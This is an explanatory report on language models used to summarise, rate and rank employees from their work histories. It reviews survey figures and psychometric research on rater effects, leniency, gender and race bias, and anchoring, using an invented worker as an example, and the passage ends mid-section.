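# Language models that judge employees from their work histories: bias, oversight and the right to challenge

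## What the model reads and what it is asked to do

Most large employers review each worker's performance once or twice a year. A manager writes an assessment, usually with a rating (a number or category, most often on a five-point scale), and the employer uses it in decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal. Over several years, these assessments build up into a work history file on each employee, which also includes feedback from colleagues, goals, results, warnings and pay decisions. Since about 2024, companies and individual managers have begun to give these files, or parts of them, to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to what they receive. The model may polish a review, summarize a career in a page, suggest the next rating or rank people for promotion.

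The practice is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. Such management is older than language models and often involves no AI. Language models add the ability to process prose. Earlier software could average five ratings, but it could do little with a sentence that a former manager wrote in irritation six years ago. A model can use that sentence in a new document, where the old judgment may carry less weight than before, the same weight or more. The result depends first on what the file contains.

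### Verdicts and evidence in the file

Several people write the file, for different purposes. Seer Interactive's *Goodbye Performance Review Fatigue* gives a typical list from a marketing agency that reviews its staff twice a year: peer reviews, self-assessments, staff feedback on their bosses, and managers' reviews. A personnel department adds warnings and pay decisions. A growing number of review platforms also pull in data from the messaging service Slack, project trackers and systems that record goals, according to Dunham's *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* (2026).

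This material divides roughly into verdicts and evidence. A verdict states what somebody concluded about the worker, such as a rating of 2, "reliable" or "lacks presence". Evidence records something that happened or that somebody measured, such as the contracts closed in a quarter, a delivery three weeks late, or a complaint from a named client on a given date. In practice, an entry counts as evidence if a second person could check it, and so correct it if it is wrong. Someone could look into the late delivery and find that a supplier caused it, but could not check "lacks presence" in the same way. The distinction is not always clear, because managers choose which events to write down and a sales figure depends on the territory as well as the seller.

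A rating is also hard to interpret without the scale it comes from. Meta introduced four categories for 2026 and expects to label about 20% of staff "Outstanding", 70% "Excellent", 7% "Needs Improvement" and 3% "Not Meeting Expectations", as Angelo reported in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026). Bonus multipliers run from 200% for "Outstanding" to zero for the lowest category. "Excellent" is therefore Meta's ordinary grade, but anyone who saw the word in a file without the expected distribution would take it for high praise, and a model could easily present it that way in a summary.

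Software can also make a bare rating look like evidence. *Accenture's top HR chief says the company's AI tool has helped employees* (Morse, 2025) describes a "feedback coach" at the consulting firm. After a project, the tool prompts colleagues to rate one another on a scale from "great work" through "neutral" to "needs improvement", and a model drafts a comment from their answers for them to edit and send. Accenture stores the comments, so a colleague who only picks a rating and approves the draft adds a whole paragraph to the file. A later reader can't easily tell it from a paragraph that somebody wrote about something they saw. Employees used the tool more than three million times in roughly nine months, and the amount of feedback rose by 89%. Accenture planned for later versions to prompt for specifics about what happened, which would help.

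Psychologists have named several common ways that verdicts drift from the evidence. Halo is the tendency to let an overall impression, or one salient trait, affect the ratings of separate qualities. A manager who finds someone difficult in meetings may also mark down that person's planning and accuracy. Leniency is the tendency to rate higher than the evidence supports, which leaves the lowest categories almost unused. A 3 out of 5 from a lenient manager can signal real dissatisfaction, because nearly everyone else has a 4. Central tendency is the habit of putting most people in the middle category, so a 3 from a manager with this habit carries little information about the employee. Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number or verdict on a later judgment. A manager who sees last year's 2 before writing this year's review tends to rate closer to 2 than one who never saw it.

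### An invented worker

The following file is invented, and deliberately small. The scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Year | Manager who rated | Rating | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | Starting level |
| 2 | A | 2 | Higher than year 1 |
| 3 | A | 3 | Higher than year 2 |
| 4 | B | 4 | Higher than year 3 |
| 5 | B | 4 | Higher than year 4 |

In year 1, after a disputed project, manager A added the written comment "not a team player" without describing what the worker did.

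The results rise every year, and the ratings have at least two possible explanations. The worker may have started badly and improved. Or manager A may have formed a low opinion during the dispute and kept it for two years, until the results became hard to ignore, and manager B, who had no part in the dispute, then rated the work as it was. The 3 in year 3 is consistent with both explanations. The average of the five ratings is exactly 3, which matches neither of the two most recent years. Anyone who wanted to know which explanation is true would have to ask about the project.

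### How the file reaches the model

A language model processes a personnel file in the same way as any other text. The employer's software, or a manager using a chat window, gives the model an instruction such as "summarise this employee's last five years", followed by the file. The model then generates its reply one fragment at a time. Each fragment is one that the model's training makes likely given the instruction, the file and the reply so far, and the model "reads" the file only in this sense.

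One worker's whole file will often fit in the model's input. If the material is larger or spread across company systems, the software first searches it and passes on only the extracts that match the request, a method called retrieval. A director at Meta, for example, has said that the company's internal assistant, Metamate, searches his documents and summarises his year and the feedback on it, according to People Matters' *After 600 layoffs in AI unit, Meta turns to chatbot*.

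Both routes matter for old judgments. The model receives Manager A's rating of 2 and the year's results both as text, and nothing marks the 2 as one person's opinion unless the file labels it that way or the instruction draws the distinction. With retrieval, a search first selects what the model receives, and anything it leaves out cannot influence the reply. A search for material on teamwork will probably return "not a team player", because the words match, and may well miss the results from years 4 and 5, which never mention teams.

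### Four degrees of delegation

Employers differ widely in how much of the work they give the model. Some only have it tidy a manager's draft, while others have it summarise the employee's history, propose a rating, or even rank people for promotion or dismissal.

**Tidying.** The manager supplies notes or a draft, and the model improves the wording. It may receive none of the older file. JPMorgan Chase, which has more than 300,000 employees, allows this for year-end reviews on its in-house system. Staff generate text from their own prompts, and the bank's guidance calls the output a "starting point" and holds employees responsible for what they submit, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, which cites the Financial Times. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reports that managers may use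 it too. The bank bans the use of AI for salary or promotion decisions, according to HR Katha's *JPMorgan Chase lets AI help write employee performance reviews* (2025). At Meta, a memo from the head of personnel announced an "AI Performance Assistant" to help staff write reviews, and HR Grapevine (2025) noted that some employees were already drafting theirs with Metamate.

Tidying can stretch. A manager who types three adjectives and gets back four paragraphs has delegated the choice of reasons along with the wording.

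In the most recent survey of this kind of use, 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. Headway, which sells a book-summary app, ran the survey, and TechRadar reported it in October 2026 in *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. TechRadar describes the result as a fall from 41% a year earlier, but the older figure appears to come from a survey of 1,000 US professionals by ZeroBounce, an email software company, which TechRadar had covered in *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI*. The two surveys had different sponsors and respondents, so they don't establish a trend. A third of managers is a fair estimate for 2026, but probably only a rough one.

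When a model **summarises** an employee's file, it selects what to include. Accenture uses stored comments to produce an "anytime performance summary". Its head of human resources, Angela Beatty, told Morse that she takes these summaries of feedback, reflections and metrics into talks with the chief executive before promotion rounds. For the invented worker, a one-page summary must either repeat "not a team player", leave it out or explain where it came from. People in the meeting may never open the underlying file, and those who don't will know only the summary's version. The review platforms that Dunham describes offer summarising as a standard function, but how often it is used is largely unknown because the large surveys don't report it separately in their headline figures.

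A model asked to propose a rating turns the work history into a number, which a manager then accepts or changes. Because the manager sees the number before forming a judgment, it can anchor that judgment. For the invented worker, the model could reasonably propose 3 (the average of all years) or 4 (the recent level). Choosing between them means deciding how long manager A's opinion should count.

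*Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports figures published in November 2026 by HiBob, which sells human resources software. According to HiBob, AI informs performance ratings in 64% of cases, promotions in 51%, pay rises in 50% and redundancies in 42%. "Informs" could mean that the AI proposed a number or that someone glanced at its summary. HiBob also offers the best case for the technology. Among HR professionals who use AI to review such decisions, 57% said it had led them to reconsider an employee whom the company had first passed over, and 73% had used AI information to challenge a manager's proposal. A model could prompt this by comparing an employee's rising results with an old low rating. But the 57% is the share of these HR professionals who recall at least one such case, so it doesn't show how many workers benefited.

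**Ranking.** At this degree the model's output compares people and points to a decision. *'It's very objective'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a far-reaching example at the food company Wonder. At least a dozen coworkers rate each employee every six months on performance, behaviour and leadership. An AI system turns these ratings and written feedback into a performance report. The company adds a score for how hard it would be to replace the person with someone at the same level, and the system combines this with the performance score to calculate whether the person should advance. Managers can override the result if they argue convincingly that the system missed something. The founder, Marc Lore, says there are "a handful of exceptions every period", fewer each time, and that the method corrects for personal bias.

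Using a dozen raters reduces the effect of any one colleague's grudge, and a fixed procedure at least applies the same steps to everyone. But the colleagues' scores are judgments, and combining them does not turn them into evidence. If the dozen share a mistaken impression, the system will pass it on as a number. Lore takes the falling number of exceptions as a sign that the model is improving, but the number would also fall if managers had stopped arguing.

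The most alarming figures on this kind of use come from résumé companies. In 2025, Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reported that six in ten managers rely on AI for decisions about their direct reports, based on a survey the company commissioned of 1,342 US managers. Of these, it reported that 78% use AI for raises, 77% for promotions, 66% for layoffs and 64% for terminations, and that more than one in five often let AI decide without human input. But according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Survey* (2025), six in ten is the share of managers who use AI at work at all, and 94% of those use it for decisions about their direct reports. That makes about 56% of managers, and if the 77% refers to them, some 43% of all managers use AI in promotion decisions. Employment lawyers introduced the findings with the words "If a recent survey is to be believed"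 in Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025).

A similar caution applies to *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), which ResumeTemplates.com commissioned in July 2026. The survey covered only managers at companies with more than 500 employees who already use AI to make decisions about their staff. Of these managers, 59% use AI in layoff choices, and 43% had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. Among those who use AI for layoffs, 80% have it weigh performance and productivity scores, more than any other factor, so the old ratings in the file are used in layoff decisions too.

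### What independent surveys add

Organisations with less to sell report lower figures, though they also asked about different things. SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 (1,908 according to its main text, 1,722 according to its methodology note). Of these, 39% worked in HR departments that had adopted AI. The leading areas were recruiting (27%), HR technology (21%), learning and development (17%) and employee experience (14%). Performance management was not among them, which suggests a share of 14% or less. Talent management was among the areas with the least use. HR Dive cites another SHRM figure, that 68% of organisations expected to use AI to monitor and evaluate performance, but this is weak evidence of how many actually do.

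For other countries the main source is the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. About 90% of the American managers said their firms had tools to evaluate workers, against an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 11% in Japan. The OECD counted software that sets targets, rewards good work, sanctions poor work or maintains a leaderboard. None of that requires AI, let alone a model that reads written reviews, so the figures don't show how common such models are. Estimates also vary widely with the definition used, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). One European survey found that 42.3% of workers were subject to algorithmic management and another found 51.3%, while a survey of enterprises found that 14.5% of firms used it.

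The gap between SHRM's figures and those of the résumé companies may exist because SHRM asked HR professionals what their departments had adopted, although some exaggeration is also likely. A manager who pastes five years of reviews into a chatbot is not adopting a tool for the department, which may never learn of it. Bloomberg Law observed in November 2025 that bot-written reviews were already in circulation, whether or not employers approved. In such cases, no company policy governs which parts of the file the model receives, and the instruction is whatever the manager types.

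## What ratings and written comments measure

The model receives a rating as a single number, but that number reflects at least both how the worker performed and how the manager who gave it tends to judge people. Nobody can separate the two from a single rating. Psychologists can separate them roughly when they have several raters for each of several hundred workers, but they have argued about the results for decades.

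### Dividing a rating's variance

Researchers work with variance, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. If every worker had a 3, there would be no variance and nothing to explain. The simplest model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = worker's part + rater's part + error

The worker's part of a rating is what everyone who rates the same person agrees on. The rater's part, which psychologists call the rater effect, reflects who gave the rating. It appears as a pattern across all of one rater's scores for a person that no other rater shares. Error is whatever remains, such as the effect of a passing mood or a slip on the form. If the three parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, so researchers can state each part's variance as a share of the total.

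*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) gives the best-known estimates of how much ratings reflect the rater and how much they reflect the worker's performance. It used two samples of managers, one of 2,350 and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. The individual rater's habits accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in the first sample and 53% in the second. That was more than twice the share explained by the manager's performance, overall and on each aspect, which was 21% in the first sample and 25% in the second. Error accounted for 11% and 18%.

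These are shares of the differences in ratings across a whole sample, so they don't mean that 60% of a particular worker's rating of 2 came from the boss. The ratings were used to coach the managers, not to set their pay, and only two of each manager's seven raters were bosses. Most of the ratings in a typical work history file come from bosses, and they do affect pay.

Later studies disagree about the split, but Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, put the worker's share of the variance in ratings at 20–30% and suggest 25% as a working figure. They argue that employers should judge a hiring test only against that share, because the test can't predict the habits of a manager the applicant hasn't met. A test whose scores correlate at .20 with later ratings explains only 4% of the total variance in those ratings, but that is 16% of the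 worker's share if the share is 25%.

### How far two supervisors agree

A more direct check is to have two supervisors rate the same people and correlate their ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the three-part model, the two supervisors' ratings have only the worker's part in common, so the correlation equals the worker's share of the variance.

Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of .52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers' overall performance. When the same supervisor rated the workers twice, the correlation was .81. Suppose one supervisor places a worker one standard deviation above average, or roughly in the top sixth of staff. With a correlation of .52, the best guess is that a second supervisor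 would place that worker only about half a standard deviation above average. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 27% chance that the second supervisor would rate the worker below average.

Newer estimates of interrater reliability are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and gives an average of .65, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argued that the older figures were too low because some studies compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of a more senior leader. In the 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the worker, they also found .65. The figure was .67 for ratings collected for research and .60 for ratings in operational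 use. At .65, the chance that the second supervisor would rate the same worker below average falls to about 20%.

A correlation of .65 is hard to reconcile with a worker's share of 21–25%. The gap arises partly because Scullen and colleagues included ratings by peers and subordinates, and partly because everyone rated was a manager, and supervisors agree less about managers. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) reports that, in a large data set on managers, two bosses' ratings of the same quality in the same person correlated at only .28 to .36. The worker's share probably ranges from about a quarter to about two thirds, depending on the job, the raters and the purpose of the ratings. Someone reading a file will rarely know where in that range its ratings fall.

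### Several scores, one impression

Many review forms ask for separate scores on qualities such as planning, teamwork and communication. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* (Lance, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) reports ratings of 520 managers. A boss's rating of how well a manager met the responsibilities of the job correlated at .79 with the same boss's rating of how well that manager led people, but at only .26 with a peer's rating of how well the manager met those responsibilities. Across all the raters, the average correlation was .81 between scores that one person gave for different qualities and .18 between scores that different people gave for the same quality.

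Halo can explain only part of the correlation between ratings of separate qualities, because capable people often do several things well. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, tried to separate the two effects using 90 years of studies. They estimated that halo inflates these correlations by 33% in supervisors' ratings and 63% in peers' ratings. A true correlation of .45 between planning and teamwork would then appear as .60 in supervisors' ratings. After they removed halo and other errors, a single general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance in performance.

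Scores for different qualities on a rating form carry little separate information. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, found that the specific qualities on the form explained between 1% and 11% of the variance in supervisors' ratings, and less than 3% once they combined all the scores into an overall rating. If one manager gives low scores for teamwork, planning and communication, the file probably contains something close to one low judgment entered three times, so a summary that reports "weaknesses in three areas" would count that judgment three times.

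These studies examined numerical ratings, and no comparable breakdown exists for written comments. But the manager who chooses the rating also writes the comment, usually in the same sitting and with the same overall impression in mind. For the invented worker, manager A's comment "not a team player" is therefore weak evidence that the 2 is accurate.

### When disagreement is information

Many psychologists dispute the idea that the rater effect is contamination. Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* that it is wrong to treat the variance between raters as measurement error. One supervisor may know an employee mainly from meetings with clients and another from managing deliveries. If the employee is good with clients and poor at logistics, the two supervisors will disagree and both will be right. The correlation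 between their ratings would then understate how much information the ratings contain about the employee. The correlation can also overstate this, because two raters may make the same mistake.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that correlations between raters do measure reliability, and that Murphy and DeShon's reasoning would rule out the traditional measurement models for job ratings and other measures in the field. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* that better estimates were available from generalizability theory, a set of methods that splits variance among many sources at once instead of counting everything two raters don't share as error. The two sides disagree about the part of a judgment that only one rater holds. Schmidt and his colleagues define it as halo, while Murphy and DeShon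 want evidence before labeling it.

If the views peculiar to each kind of rater were mere bias, they should be unrelated to independent measures of ability. Lance and colleagues tested this in a study of 261 US Air Force mechanics. They isolated the distinctive part of self-ratings, supervisors' ratings and peers' ratings, and compared it with mechanical aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. A second study, with 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties, largely repeated the result. Among 440 participants in an executive MBA programme, the view peculiar to subordinates correlated most strongly with measures of leadership skill, and the view peculiar to peers with interpersonal skill. This is roughly what one would expect if subordinates see how someone leads and peers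 see how someone gets on with colleagues.

This is good evidence that bosses, peers and subordinates each see something real. It is weaker evidence about two bosses who disagree. Older studies typically used one rater from each group or averaged the group's ratings, so they couldn't distinguish the shared view of, say, peers from the habits of one peer. Hoffman and colleagues separated the two in a data set of 2,350 managers and a second large one. On average, the individual rater accounted for about 55% of the variance in ratings, the shared viewpoint of bosses, peers or subordinates for 22%, and general performance that all raters agreed on for only about 4%. They argued that the statistical method of Scullen and colleagues had attributed variance to the worker that was due to the viewpoint. Hoffman's results support Lance on viewpoints, but the individual rater is still by far the largest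 influence.

*The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2020) criticised Hoffman's analysis for drawing two raters at random from each group and not keeping track of raters who had assessed several people. Its own analysis identified every rater in two samples, the first with 392 managers and 1,495 raters and the second with 342 managers and 2,636 raters. Viewpoint accounted for 31–58% of the variance and general performance for 27–39%. Individual raters' quirks seemed to be a minor problem, accounting for 17% of the variance in the first sample and 6% in the second, and only 9% and 4% after ratings were averaged within each group.

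The 2022 study, by the same team, used only the supervisors' ratings from the same two samples. General performance accounted for more than 27% of the variance, and raters for about half or more in most of the analyses. The two results are compatible because, when bosses, peers, subordinates and clients all contribute, the differences between their viewpoints outweigh individual raters' quirks. Those differences are absent when only supervisors contribute, so the individual supervisor's influence stands out. An ordinary work history file is much closer to the supervisor-only case.

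Jackson and colleagues also estimated how reliable supervisors' ratings would be if part of the rater effect were real information. No study has measured that part in supervisors' ratings, so they borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates perform several different exercises. There, 34–38% of the variance came from people performing differently in different exercises. When they counted the same proportion of the rater effect as information, reliability rose from .50 to as much as .69 in one sample and from .49 to .66 in the other. This is a large improvement, but it still falls short of what psychologists usually accept for a test. The borrowed figure may also be too high, since assessment centres design their exercises to differ from one another.

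Perhaps a third of what looks like a manager's quirk in a file may be something the manager really saw, but only in one setting. Manager A's opinion of the invented worker could be accurate about how that person behaved on A's projects but a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere.

### Five ratings by one manager

A long file looks like a lot of evidence. How much it really contains depends on how many people wrote it, and a small calculation shows why. Take illustrative shares of 25 for the worker, 55 for the rater and 20 for error, close to what Scullen and colleagues found. Suppose the file holds *n* ratings from *m* managers who each gave the same number. If someone averages them all, the share of the variance in that average that reflects the worker is

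25 / (25 + 55/*m* + 20/*n*)

The worker's part is the same in every rating, so averaging doesn't change it. Errors differ from year to year and partly cancel, which is why the formula divides 20 by the number of ratings. A manager's habits affect every rating that manager gives, so they cancel only when the average includes ratings from different managers.

| Ratings in the file | Worker | Rater | Error | Share reflecting the worker |
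|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 25 | 55 | 20 | 25% |
| Five by one manager | 25 | 55 | 4 | about 30% |
| Three by one manager, two by another | 25 | 28.6 | 4 | about 43% |
| Five by five managers | 25 | 11 | 4 | 62.5% |

Four more years under the same manager raise the share from 25% to about 30%. Even an endless series of ratings by that manager would bring it only to 31%. Five managers who each write one review bring it to 62.5%. The invented worker, with three ratings from A and two from B, falls in between at about 43%. (The formula needs a small adjustment there, because A has more weight in the average than B.)

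The example assumes that the worker's performance stays level, that each manager's habits stay fixed and that the managers judge independently. None of these assumptions is quite true. People improve, and managers who read their predecessors' ratings before writing their own are not independent. Jackson and colleagues used data from only one round of ratings, which can't show how stable a manager's view of a worker is over the years. The 1996 meta-analysis suggests it is fairly stable, since the same supervisor's ratings correlated at .81 across occasions.

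Ratings from five managers still reflect the worker more than five ratings from one manager under assumptions more favorable to ratings. If two supervisors' ratings agree at .52 and a single supervisor's ratings agree with each other at .81, about 52% of the variance comes from the worker, 29% from the rater and 19% from error. The worker then accounts for about 61% of the variance in five ratings by one manager, and about 84% in ratings by five managers. If we instead keep the original shares but count a third of the rater effect as real information about the worker, as Murphy and DeShon's argument would allow, the two figures become about 52% and 72%. The gap narrows, but a fifth rating from the same manager still adds less information than a first rating from another manager.

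If an employee's file contains five annual ratings but doesn't show who gave each one, neither the model nor the manager who reads its output can tell whether the ratings reflect the opinions of five people or of one person over five years. A phrase such as "consistently rated below expectations" could describe either case.

### Why managers rate too high

The rater effect combines a manager's general generosity or severity with their view of the particular worker. Jackson and colleagues could separate the two in supervisors' ratings from the first of their two samples, a manufacturing company. General generosity or severity accounted for 17–22% of the variance, and the pairing of supervisor and worker for 26–34%.

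Managers are more often too generous than too harsh, and much of this generosity is probably deliberate. A manager who gives a low rating has to defend it to the worker in person, then work with them for another year, and perhaps deal with an appeal or a resignation. A high rating causes the manager few problems. It may also win a pay rise for someone the manager wants to keep, or encourage someone who is struggling. Kevin Murphy, the psychologist who wrote with DeShon, has described models in which office politics and the rater's own goals influence the rating. In these models, a manager may know that the work was mediocre and still give it a 4.

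As this explanation predicts, managers rate more leniently, and with more halo, when the result affects pay or promotion than when only a researcher will see it. The lower agreement that Speer and colleagues found in operational use (.60 against .67) is consistent with this, though other differences between the samples could also explain it. Managers may also lower a rating, for instance when they want a worker to leave and need a record to support it. In the file, inflated and deflated ratings look the same as honest ones.

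Lenient ratings hide poor performance. A worker who performed poorly may have several years of 4s on file, which leaves a later manager with no record of the problem and the worker with no warning. Leniency also makes a lone 3 among 4s hard to interpret, since the 3 may be a coded complaint or may come from a manager who uses the whole scale.

A more lenient manager can also make a worker appear to improve. The invented worker's rating rose from 2 to 4 over the years when manager B replaced manager A. Suppose A's average rating across the team was 2.6 and B's was 3.9. Then the 3 in year 3 was 0.4 above A's average, while the 4 in year 4 was only 0.1 above B's. The worker's results rose every year, so some of the improvement was real, but the rise from 3 to 4 would mostly reflect B's leniency. Nobody could work this out from the worker's own file, because it doesn't contain the ratings that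 A and B gave to other people.

An employer does hold those ratings, and Foster and colleagues suggest comparing raters to estimate and adjust for each one's leniency. *On putting the horse raters and criteria before the cart*, a reply to their paper, objects that this is often infeasible because it needs enough ratings from each rater. A manager with four direct reports produces only four ratings a year, and a high average may reflect a good team rather than a lenient manager. Adjusting for leniency also doesn't remove the larger component, which is one manager's view of one worker.

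### Gender and race

Combining many managers' assessments in one file largely cancels out biases peculiar to each manager, but not biases that many of them share. Shared biases are also hard to detect with the methods described so far, because whatever raters agree on is attributed to the worker. Foster and colleagues point out that when supervisors share a bias against a group, it increases both the share of variance attributed to the worker and the agreement between supervisors. The bias would therefore make the ratings look better on both measures.

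The largest body of evidence on race is meta-analyses of American studies. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A reexamination of Black-White mean differences in work performance*, found that white workers scored an average of 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black workers on measures of work performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the average white worker would score higher than about 61% of Black workers. This gap explains less than 2% of the variance in individual scores, so it would be almost unnoticeable in the studies of rater effects.

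The gap between groups can still grow, relative to the spread of ratings, when a file combines ratings from several managers. Suppose every manager's ratings contain the same gap of 0.27 standard deviations. With the illustrative shares above, averaging five ratings by five managers cuts the variance from 100 to 40, because individual habits and errors partly cancel. The gap stays as wide as before, but because the spread is narrower, it now equals about 0.43 standard deviations. Averaging makes the gap clearer whether it reflects a difference in performance or a bias the managers share, and it also makes a shared bias look like consensus.

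The gap could have several causes, and its size doesn't show which ones apply. Raters may be biased. One group may have had worse assignments, less training or less help from colleagues, so its measured performance is lower because of conditions the employer created. The groups may also do different jobs or have different lengths of service. McKay and McDaniel found that the gap varied most with the kind of performance measured and with how heavily that performance depended on cognitive skills, which a uniform prejudice among raters wouldn't easily explain.

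*Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) compared ratings with measures that involve less judgment, covering the quality and quantity of work and absence. The differences between Black and white workers on objective measures were similar to those in ratings, or somewhat larger. This counts against the idea that raters' prejudice alone produces the gap. It doesn't show that the ratings are unbiased, because objective measures can also reflect unequal treatment, such as the assignment of poorer sales territories, and two gaps of the same size can have different causes.

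A stronger design compares a prediction with what happened later. In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large retail chain. Managers there rated employees on current performance and on "potential", meaning how far they expected someone to go. On average, women received higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30–50% of the gender gap in promotions. Women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating, so later performance did not justify the lower ratings, yet women's next potential ratings were still low.

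Comparing managers' forecasts with later performance comes much closer to showing bias than a raw gap in ratings does. Some doubt remains because managers also judge the later performance, but a bias against women in those judgments would make this result less likely to appear. A rating of "potential" is also almost entirely a matter of judgment, and it was the measure on which women at this company did worse.

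Researchers have studied written comments less than ratings. *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life* (Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues, 2020) compared the language of performance reviews at a large technology company with the ratings. Managers described men and women differently and also valued similar descriptions differently. Language about taking charge was associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women. This matters for any model that reads comments, because deleting names and pronouns would remove neither pattern. The study is weaker evidence of bias than the retail study because the researchers saw the reviews but not the behaviour, and two employees described as assertive may have behaved quite differently.

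Bias can also enter after the rating. Castilla (2008), in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, examined the records of almost 9,000 employees at a large service company that tied pay to performance reviews. Women and members of ethnic minorities received smaller pay increases than white men with the same ratings. Differences in ratings therefore can't explain the gap, although employees with equal ratings could still differ in ways the records don't capture. Pay decisions also go into the work history, so a later reader may take a series of small raises as separate evidence of modest performance, even though the employee's ratings matched those of colleagues who received larger raises.

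The cleanest test of bias in evaluators is an experiment that gives them files that are identical except for a randomly assigned name. Any difference in the average rating must then come from the name. The experiment is unrealistic, though, because participants rate a stranger on paper, with no working relationship and nothing at stake. Real workplaces occasionally allow a more realistic but less controlled test, when an employee changes manager while the work stays the same, or when a company hides one input, such as employees' self-ratings, from its managers for a year.

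## How earlier ratings shape later ones

The calculation of what five ratings are worth assumed that managers judge independently. In practice, a manager writing this year's review can usually see last year's rating, and often gave it. Successive ratings will be similar partly because good workers mostly stay good. They may also be similar because of carry-over, the influence of an earlier rating on a later one beyond what the later evidence supports. These two causes are hard to tell apart in most research on human raters.

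### Four ways an old judgment survives

An old rating can influence later ones through anchoring, where people who see the old number rate closer to it. If so, the old number should affect everyone who sees it, including a new manager who has never met the worker, and hiding it should remove the effect.

An old judgment can also influence what a manager notices. Müller and Weinschenk (2015), in *Rater Bias and Incentive Provision*, describe a tendency to seek out information that confirms an early impression and to discount the rest. A remark like "not a team player" would be enough to create that impression, even without a numerical rating. Two managers with opposite first impressions of the same employee would then collect different incidents from the same year. Hiding the old rating wouldn't help if the manager remembers the opinion behind it.

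A manager who promoted someone, or who fought for a low rating, has a reason to defend that decision in later ratings. This commitment should affect only that manager's ratings, so its effect should end when the worker moves to another manager.

Finally, some managers believe that ability and character hardly change. Such a manager will attribute a good year after two bad ones to luck, and is likely to be just as slow to recognize a decline. A change of manager helps only if the new one doesn't share this belief.

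These routes would affect the invented worker's ratings differently. Manager B inherited ratings of 2, 2 and 3 and gave a 4. Commitment can't have affected B's rating, because B gave none of the earlier ones and had nothing to defend. Anchoring could have lowered it, in which case B would have rated the worker higher than 4 without seeing the file.

### Last year's number

The simplest test is to give people the same description of a worker and change only last year's rating. Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2017) did this with some 600 public employees in Italy, and *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues) repeated it with 1,221 in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined a subordinate who had met most goals, got on well with colleagues and showed moderate creativity. Half read that they had given this person 51 out of 100 the year before, and half read 91. They then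 said whether this year's rating should be higher or lower than last year's, and gave a new rating.

In Britain, the average new rating was 69.7 when the earlier rating was 51 and 88.2 when it was 91. The Italian averages were almost the same, at 71.1 and 88.5. A 40-point difference in the earlier rating therefore changed the new one by about 18 points. Management experience did not prevent this effect, as the gap among British participants who were managers was nearly 21 points.

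These effects are large, but the experiment's design favoured large effects. Participants had to compare the worker with the old rating before answering, which real reviews rarely require. They also had only three vague facts about the worker's year, so they had good reason to use last year's rating as well. The experiment therefore shows that people rely on the old rating, but not that they rely on it too much. And because participants were told they had given the old rating themselves, some of the effect could come from wanting to stay consistent with their earlier judgment.

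As a remedy, Nagtegaal and colleagues asked other participants to write down two reasons why the old rating might be too low (for the 51) or too high (for the 91). This cut the gap between the groups from 18.6 points to 9.8. Some of that reduction may be simple compliance, since the instruction told people whether the old rating was too high or too low. A manager with a real file doesn't know that. Explaining the bias to people seems to help less. Nagtegaal and colleagues note that an educational exercise tested by the Italian team failed to overcome anchoring, although Cantarelli and Belle (2020), in *Behavioral Public HR*, eliminated two other biases, the pull of majority opinion and the effect of how options are worded.

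### A year without self-ratings

The most informative field study is *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* (Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, 2025), which examined four annual review cycles, from 2015 to 2018, at a multinational financial services firm. Employees there rate themselves on a five-point scale, and managers normally see these self-ratings before giving their own ratings, but in 2016 they could not. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, the cause was a software glitch, while Bohnet and colleagues wrote in an earlier working paper that the firm ran short of time. Nobody had planned the change or known of it in advance, and average self-ratings were no different that year.

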